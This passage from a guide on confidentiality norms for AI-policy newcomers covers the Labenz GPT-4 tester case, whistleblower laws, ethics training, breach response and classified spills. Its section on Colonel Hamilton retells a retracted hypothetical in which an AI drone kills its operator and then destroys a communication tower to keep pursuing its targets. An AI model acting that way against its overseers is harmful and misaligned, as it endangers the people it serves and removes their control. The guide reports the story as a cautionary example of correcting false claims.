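Labenz did not break a confidence by speaking to the director. OpenAI's board governed the company and had the right to supervise its managers, so a director was entitled to hear what a tester had found.

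Labenz's decision to talk to his friends is harder to defend. They didn't work on the model, and he says none of them had heard a credible account of what it could do. OpenAI's staff had told testers that everything outside the testing was under lockdown. Labenz hasn't published any agreement he signed, so it's unclear whether he breached a contract, but he probably broke a confidence. His warning to staff that he would tell someone above them doesn't change this, because they never said he could describe the model to outsiders.

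It was a small breach, made in good faith, and he could have avoided it. He only needed to tell his friends, "I'm testing an unreleased product and I'm worried about how the company is handling it. Who on the board would you approach?" He could also have written to a director without an introduction, since the directors' names were public.

OpenAI was entitled to stop giving secrets to someone who had passed them on. But it had given its testers no way to raise a concern outside the team running the project, and it removed one of the most active testers for seeking a way to do so. Labenz blames the programme's design and thinks he handled everything about as well as he could have. He wants agreements with testers to protect them from removal for reporting concerns. A simpler step for a newcomer offered pre-release access is to ask, before she starts, for the name of someone outside the testing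 team whom she may contact.

The director asked the team about Labenz, heard that he was untrustworthy and ended the conversation. Before giving any details, a newcomer can guard against this by asking, "Will you tell management that this came from me?" She can also offer evidence that the director can check without her, as Labenz did when he urged the director to use the model.

He has since said that a person who stays silent can always speak later. That is good advice when the danger lies in a future model, as it did here, but it would have been poor advice if he had thought GPT-4 itself was about to cause a catastrophe.

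### Whom the law protects in December 2026

Labenz would have had little legal protection in 2022, and an outside tester in California has hardly more now.

| Law | Status | Company employees | Contractors | Outside fellows and testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, with wider rights for safety staff | No | No |
| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Applies since August 2, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if they learned of the breach through their work |
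| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | Would be covered | Accounts differ | Probably not, unless they work for the company under contract |

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the most powerful models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It's unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. Both tiers cover only people whose employment contracts come under California law.

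A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee may report such a risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. A company can't use a contract to prevent these reports, but the permitted recipients don't include journalists or friends at think tanks.

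The law also requires companies to let these employees report anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that the employee must receive monthly updates and that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. An officer or director whom the employee accuses doesn't receive the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Such a channel would have spared Labenz much of his trouble, but it isn't open to people like him.

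A paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's AI bill before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The criticism is fair, because companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators to find dangers.

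Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and its text also mentions volunteers and trainees. It probably covers a fellow who spends six months inside a company, but probably not someone who hears about a breach from a friend, because that person didn't learn of it through work.

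The directive depends on national laws, and some countries have implemented it better than others. It protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. The EU's AI Office has its own reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

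No US federal law yet specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Whistleblower Network News' *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability* says that victims of retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and that no employment agreement could waive these rights.

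The bill's lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). In June he and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not finished that bill by mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

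Sources differ on whom the bill would cover. Legal 500 says it includes independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor protection as an improvement made by the defence amendment. Neither version is law, so nobody should rely on either when deciding whether to speak.

Congress may also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in areas such as transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors wants more protective state laws to survive. It isn't clear how the bill would affect SB 53's whistleblower terms.

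Other laws protect some newcomers. New York protects contractors and employees, including those who work in AI, who report a serious danger to public health or safety. Staff of US federal contractors and grantees have some protection when they report misconduct or danger connected with the contract or grant, so a think-tank researcher on a federal grant may be covered for reports about that project. The House Oversight Democrats (2026) describe a bipartisan bill that would strengthen those rights and stop nondisclosure agreements from waiving them. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal civil servants but not congressional staff, so a fellow in a Senate office should ask a lawyer what protection she has before she reports anything.

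### Speaking out after leaving

Some people resign before they speak publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned, partly because AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that his statement added to public alarm. Senators were then negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, though President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign such a bill. Reuters does not report that Coxon's resignation shaped the bill.

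The quoted remark discloses no test result, product or plan. It attributes a belief to colleagues, but Coxon named nobody, and Anthropic's leaders had already called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Coxon was also free to criticise, as departing OpenAI staff had not been before May 2024. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, though it had never tied them to vested equity, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

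A public statement like Coxon's isn't a protected report under SB 53, which covers disclosures to authorities and to certain people inside the company. A former employee who speaks to the press is safest when she gives her own opinion and relies on public facts. If she also has evidence of a specific danger, she should leave it out of her resignation letter and give it, through a lawyer, to a regulator, who can demand the company's records.

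A newcomer who speaks out the way Coxon did loses her salary and her access to the evidence, and few reporters will call about the resignation of someone who has been in the job for a year. If she still trusts anyone at the company to act, she will usually achieve more by raising the concern internally.

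## Teaching the norms and responding to mistakes

Newcomers learn most norms of discretion from a mentor, so what they learn depends on how he teaches. If a mentor only tells a newcomer to be careful, she has to make a mistake to find out what he meant.

### What fellowships say about their training

Fellowships advertise training mainly in policy skills. The Horizon Institute will train its 2027 fellows part-time and online from January to March. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), they will learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy, then spend a weekend in Washington with dozens of technology specialists. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that fellows also hear advice from guest speakers with long experience in policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank,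 starts its fellowship with two weeks of training, project workshops and roundtables in Washington, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026).

Any of these sessions could include advice on confidences, but an applicant can't tell from a list of topics whether they will. She can ask who will explain the terms of closed meetings and whom she should call if she makes a mistake. If the organisers say "your mentor", she should ask him the same questions in her first week.

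### What studies of ethics training found

Universities have taught research ethics for decades, and researchers have often measured the results. In 2017 Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences. On average, training raised people's knowledge by 0.78 standard deviations but their moral judgement by only 0.25. (A gain of 0.5 puts the average trained person ahead of about 69% of an untrained group.)

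Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022) checked such findings in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, using a narrower set of 30 studies, only 13 of which were also in Watts and colleagues' review. Katsarov's team compared courses by what learners did with ethical problems.

| What learners did | Gain in knowledge | Gain in judgement | Gain in attitudes, behaviour and noticing problems |
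|---|---|---|---|
| Studied theory without working on practical problems | 0.53 | Too few studies | 0.30 |
| Discussed cases impersonally | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Worked out how they would handle a problem, including the emotions involved | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Courses in the last row used methods such as role play and personal coaching. They beat impersonal discussion by about half a standard deviation on both knowledge and judgement. Yet half of the 99 research integrity teachers in a European survey thought discussing cases was the best method.

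Learners who applied written rules to cases gained more knowledge than those who only heard about the rules, but their judgement didn't improve. Across all outcomes, courses that left rules out did better than those that covered them superficially. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that people resist conclusions they haven't reached for themselves, and may think less hard about a problem once they have seen the official answer.

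These results support practice over lectures, but they don't show that training prevents misconduct. Only five of the 75 effects, covering 121 people, concerned behaviour. That category also included what people planned to do and how confident they felt. Katsarov and colleagues chose their best statistical models from hundreds they tried, which makes a good fit easier to find by chance. A general test of moral reasoning showed no significant gain in any of the studies.

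Other reviews are less encouraging. Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016) interviewed two researchers about their review of 31 studies with more than 9,500 participants. They had found some effect on attitudes but "minimal (or short-lived)" effects on knowledge. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined 25 programmes and found minimal effects on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. The reviews covered different courses, so their findings don't directly contradict each other, but the weaker results make the larger gains look less dependable.

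*Effects of a novel responsible conduct of research training* (2026), a newer experiment, tested whether people keep using what they learn. Researchers who took a revised course scored higher on professional decision-making than those who took the standard one. People who had scored low before the course still showed gains six months later. An extra exercise meant to help participants apply the skills at work did not increase how often they reported using them, although most of those interviewed about it thought it had helped. A mentor therefore shouldn't judge the teaching by whether the newcomer enjoyed it.

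This evidence applies only partly to AI policy. Research ethics has published codes, while AI policy mentors disagree about questions such as how openly to discuss extinction, so there is often no agreed answer to test against. The studies also measured courses, not individual mentoring. Still, they give mentors good reason to have newcomers practise, since practice takes little effort and worked at least as well as the alternatives on most measures.

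### What newcomers see senior people do

Medical educators use the term "hidden curriculum" for what students pick up by watching their seniors. *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice* (Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues, 2016) reports how often medical students saw patient confidentiality breached during placements at a large Spanish hospital. The study trained 99 students to note breaches, two of whom dropped out. Over four academic years, the students observed for 33,157 hours and recorded 520 breaches, about five per student. The study puts the rate at one every 62.5 hours.

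More than half of the breaches involved looking up patients' details or sharing them with people who had no part in their care. Almost 38% happened in corridors, lifts and other public places. In an earlier study cited by Beltran-Aroca and colleagues, observers on 259 hospital lift rides heard remarks that breached confidentiality on 14% of them.

Doctors made up 51.4% of the staff involved in the Spanish breaches, residents (doctors still in training) 18.8%, and students 1.1%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the observers were students who mostly worked under doctors and may have overlooked one another's lapses. The study shows that newcomers often see experienced colleagues break written rules. It can't show how people absorb unwritten rules, because it covered one hospital and did not examine whether students copied what they saw.

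Beltran-Aroca and colleagues think most confidentiality breaches came from carelessness or ignorance. They cite surveys in which doctors knew that confidentiality mattered, but many didn't know how to protect it in daily work. AI policy staff handle fewer private facts than hospital staff, but they too talk in corridors and cafés. If a mentor on a train names a senator's aide while complaining about a meeting, the newcomer will reasonably conclude that this is normal.

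### How a mentor can pass the norms on

**A page of ground rules.** A newcomer needs to know on her first day about any law or contract that binds her, because nobody should learn those rules by trial and error. The mentor can put them on one page with the office's other rules, saying where each comes from and who can waive it. A think tank's page might look like this:

| Ground rule | Where it comes from | Who can waive it |
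|---|---|---|
| Keep the company's test results inside the testing team | Our contract with the company | The company |
| Ask the official who sent you a draft before you show it to anyone | Our promise to the official | The official |
| Find out a closed meeting's terms before it starts, and follow them | The host | The host, or a speaker for their own remarks |
| Show me anything you plan to publish about a company we test | Office policy | Me |
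| Avoid posting photographs of private dinners | My advice | You |
| Tell me about a slip on the day you notice it | Office policy | Nobody |

Underneath, the page should say that she may write about anything she can support from public sources, and that none of its rules stop her from telling anyone the law allows about a crime, harassment or danger.

Five minutes before a sensitive meeting, the mentor and newcomer can agree who will speak for the organisation and what confidential information they must not reveal. Afterwards, the newcomer should sort what she heard into what is public, what is nonpublic and what she should keep to herself, before the mentor gives his opinion. Suppose an agency official said that his testing team has 12 staff, that a draft rule will be late, and that his director dislikes the rule. The newcomer might find the staff number in a published budget, treat the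 delay as nonpublic and keep the remark about the director to herself. If she puts the delay in the wrong group, the mentor can correct the misunderstanding before it does any harm.

In a shared review, the mentor and the newcomer mark up the same draft separately and then compare their edits. The mentor should label each of his changes as required or optional and explain why. If he deletes a sentence without explanation, the newcomer can't tell whether it broke a contract or he just disliked it.

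Katsarov and colleagues' results suggest that a mentor teaching with real cases should stop the story at the moment of decision. The mentor could describe how Nathan Labenz asked OpenAI's staff whether they had a plan for controlling GPT-4's successors, and how they said they couldn't describe it. The mentor then asks the newcomer, "Whom do you call, and what is your first sentence?" and waits for her answer before explaining that Labenz consulted friends and lost his place on the testing team. The cases should include someone who followed the rules and still lost a post, such as Collin Burns, so that she doesn't assume everyone who loses one was careless.

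A newcomer's access can widen as she earns trust. She can begin with public documents, then take notes in meetings, receive drafts and finally meet officials alone. The mentor should tell her what earns each step, such as asking about the confidentiality terms of three meetings without a reminder. The mentor should count it in her favour if she promptly reports her own mistake, but should ignore whether they agree about AI policy, so that access doesn't become a reward for loyalty.

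### Five test scenarios

The mentor should ask the newcomer to say her reply aloud, as if the other person were on the phone. Her reasons matter more than whether she matches the wording below.

1. **A funder asks for gossip.** An officer at the foundation that pays your salary calls to ask which senators are wavering on a testing bill. A staffer told you yesterday in private. *A good answer:* "I can send you what senators have said publicly, but I don't pass on private conversations." The mentor should listen for whether she treats the funder like any other outsider. It would be a bad sign if she shared the names because the foundation supports the bill, or pretended not to know them.

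2. **A reporter has the facts right.** You are testing an unreleased model under a nondisclosure agreement. A reporter emails an accurate description of a failure you saw and asks you to confirm it. *A good answer:* "I don't comment on unreleased models." She then tells her manager about the email. She should recognise that confirming a rumour adds information and that denying it would be a lie. The best answers go further and point out that she must give the same reply when a rumour is false. Otherwise reporters will learn to read her refusal to comment as a yes.

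3. **Someone else breaks the terms.** The invitation to a roundtable said only that it was "private". The next morning a participant posts the names of those who attended, and a friend asks you whether the list is right. *A good answer:* "You'd have to ask the host." She also makes sure the host has seen the post. The mentor should check that she doesn't think another person's post releases her. She should also be slow to accuse the participant, because "private" has no standard meaning and the host may have allowed the post.

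4. **Reviewers want a cut.** Two reviewers ask you to remove a paragraph that explains how you got around a chatbot's safeguards. You think they are overcautious. *A good answer:* "Could you tell me what someone could do with it? I'll leave it out for now and ask a specialist outside our group." She should see that the most optimistic person in a group shouldn't decide alone, which is the point of the unilateralist's curse. She should also expect the reviewers to give a reason, and be willing to publish the rest of the paper meanwhile.

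5. **A friendly official might be annoyed.** You have written an article criticising an agency's testing plan, entirely from public hearings and documents. A colleague says to drop it because an official there has been helpful. *A good answer:* "I'll check my facts and warn the official the day before, but I'd like to publish it." The newcomer should notice that no confidence is at stake. The official may become less helpful, which she and her manager can weigh against the value of the article. If she abandons it "to be safe", she has learned to avoid criticism rather than to protect secrets.

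The last scenario should not teach newcomers to stay silent. Mentors who write their own scenarios should include some like it, because newcomers who are tested only on keeping quiet may stop distinguishing secrets from opinions.

### How teaching goes wrong

Mentors sometimes pass on rumours as rules. A newcomer might hear that worrying publicly about AI will keep her from getting a security clearance, although the US government's published guidelines don't list that as a reason for refusal. Her mentor may have heard it from someone who lost a clearance for another reason. Mentors can avoid spreading rumours by saying how they know something: "The contract says so", "I saw it happen once", or "People say this, but I've never checked." Many people may repeat a warning that few have tested, as Oliver and Cairney found with published advice on influencing policy.

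Fear is harder to spot, because a newcomer who writes nothing makes no visible mistakes. If her job allows her to publish under her own name and she hasn't done so after six months, the mentor should ask why. He can set her an early task with no confidential material, such as summarizing a public hearing. Fear also makes breaches worse, because a newcomer who expects to lose her job over a misdirected email may wait a day to report it, hoping nobody noticed.

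People with friends in government also have an advantage. They can ask them what "on background" means or whether a particular office objects to note-taking, while an engineer who has just moved to Washington may have nobody to ask. This adds to the advantage that well-connected people already have when officials look for advisers through their networks. Fellowships could narrow the gap by publishing their ground rules and giving them to every applicant. The rules could cover most of these norms, though not the preferences of particular officials.

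Finally, a mentor has his own reputation to protect. If he introduced the newcomer to a committee, its staff may blame him for an article she publishes, so he has a reason to advise against publishing even when the article would help her and the public. His advice may still be good, but she can ask him, "Would you say the same if I didn't work with you?" and get a second opinion from someone outside the organisation. A fellowship should also give each fellow a contact who has no say over her contract, since she may not want to admit a mistake to someone who does.

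### What to do after a breach

Suppose a newcomer writes a summary of a workshop for her manager. It says that a named Senate staffer expects his boss to abandon a bill. Her email program autocompletes the wrong address, and the summary goes to a mailing list of 60 people.

1. **Stop the spread.** She should write to the list at once: "I sent an email at 2:10 by mistake. Please don't read, forward or quote it." She shouldn't repeat or describe the contents. If the summary is on a shared drive, she should turn off the link. Recalling an email rarely works once it has left the organisation, so she shouldn't rely on it.

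2. **Tell the person whose confidence it was.** She should call the staffer before he hears from someone else: "I've made a mistake. An email with your comment about the bill went to about 60 people, mostly at think tanks. I've asked them not to forward it. Is there anyone you'd like me to contact?" He may need to warn his boss, so he needs the facts before a long apology.

3. **Tell her supervisor.** If she can't reach the staffer within a few minutes, she should do this first. When the information belongs to a company, she should go to her supervisor before calling anyone there, because the contract may say who must notify the company and how quickly.

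4. **Keep the records.** She needs the original email, the list of recipients and any replies. Deleting them would look like concealment, and could be a crime if a lawsuit is likely. The staffer may later ask who received it, a question that Aschenbrenner couldn't at first answer at OpenAI. She also shouldn't press recipients in government to delete the email, since the law may require them to keep it.

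5. **Correct the public record if it is wrong.** If a newspaper misquotes the summary, the staffer should help decide whether to respond, because correcting one detail may confirm the others.

6. **Write down the cause.** Half a page is enough. Here the cause was automatic address completion, so the newcomer could turn it off or send confidential summaries as links that only her manager can open. "I must be more careful" isn't a useful entry because it changes nothing. The note should leave out the staffer's remark, or it becomes another copy of the secret.

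The staffer may stop confiding in her anyway, and she should accept that. An employer can reasonably respond more severely to a deliberate leak, or to the same slip made three times, than to a slip she reported within minutes. If it punishes all slips equally, newcomers will have less reason to report them.

### Colonel Hamilton's rogue drone

Public corrections matter most when someone has said something false, as Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, did in 2023. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London that May, he described a simulated drone that killed its operator for keeping it from its targets, and he presented the simulation as one the Air Force had run. Gizmodo Australia quotes him as saying "We trained the system" not to kill the operator, after which the drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

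The Society published a report of the talk, and the story spread widely online. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that the Air Force denied on a Thursday evening that it had run the test, and that the Society published Hamilton's retraction on the Friday. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* dates the Society's notice to June 2. In the notice, the Society said that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test* reports that Hamilton had contacted the Society himself.

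Hamilton handled much of this well. He went to the original publisher, so the correction appeared beside the claim, and he said plainly that the Air Force had "never run that experiment". He also kept his opinion separate from the facts, adding that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. But "mis-spoke" is a weak description of a detailed story told in the past tense. Because the Society's notice followed the Air Force's denial, readers could also suspect that his employer had pressured him into the correction.

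A correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the mistake. PC Gamer updated *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, and The War Zone updated its article too, but Full Fact was checking a tweet that contained a screenshot, which wouldn't change when the Society updated its page. Saying "this is a thought experiment" before telling the story is better protection.

A newcomer is more likely to repeat a story like this than to invent one. If she had put the drone story in a briefing for congressional staff on June 1, she should have written to every office that received it: "My briefing said the Air Force had simulated a drone killing its operator. The Air Force hasn't run that simulation. Please disregard that paragraph. The rest doesn't depend on it." If the rest did depend on it, she would have to withdraw the briefing. Sending a correction would be embarrassing, but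 less so than hearing a senator repeat the story.

### When the material is classified

A spill happens when someone puts classified information on a computer system that isn't approved to hold it, for example by typing a secret into an ordinary email. Some of the usual steps for responding to a mistake would make a spill worse.

| Step | Ordinary confidence | Classified spill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the spread | Ask recipients not to forward it | Secure any papers, and let security staff contain the computer systems |
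| Tell people | Call the person who confided in you, and your supervisor | Tell your supervisor and security officer at once, without repeating the secret on an ordinary phone |
| Keep records | Save the email and the list of recipients | Don't delete, copy or forward anything |
| Correct the public record | Correct false statements | Neither confirm nor deny, unless someone with authority tells you to speak |
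| Find the cause | Write a short note | Cooperate with the formal inquiry |

The US Department of Commerce's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Security Incidents* sets out what its staff must do when classified material is lost. These rules matter in AI policy because CAISI is part of the department. Anyone who discovers or suspects a loss must take custody of the material if possible, notify a supervisor and the local security officer immediately, and complete the first part of an incident report. If a computer, copier or email account is involved, they must also call a 24-hour security centre. The department's inquiry can lead to the suspension of a person's clearance.

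Deleting the email can destroy evidence of where the information went, even though it may feel responsible. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a Defense Department guide, tells leaders to isolate the spill and preserve evidence for investigators. It also warns staff not to download classified material they see on the internet, and not to confirm or deny that it is genuine. If Hamilton had accidentally described a real secret test, he could not have corrected himself publicly as he did.

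The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) requires officials to notify the owner of the information, contain the spill, and form a team to establish when it happened, what caused it, who had access and where the information is now. The team also considers whether the material was properly classified and whether further investigation would increase the damage. Its final report must recommend ways to prevent another spill, such as new procedures, new technology or more training. The instruction predates the current White House order on classification, so staff should follow their own agency's latest procedure.

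The instruction also applies to private and commercial systems, so a spill can affect a think tank whose staff have no clearances. The cleanup methods it lists range from deleting a file to giving up the storage device. If an official accidentally emails an uncleared newcomer something that looks classified, the newcomer should stop reading, leave the message where it is and call her employer's lawyer, who can arrange for the agency's security staff to deal with it. She may lose her laptop for a while, and should ask the security staff before copying her other files from it.
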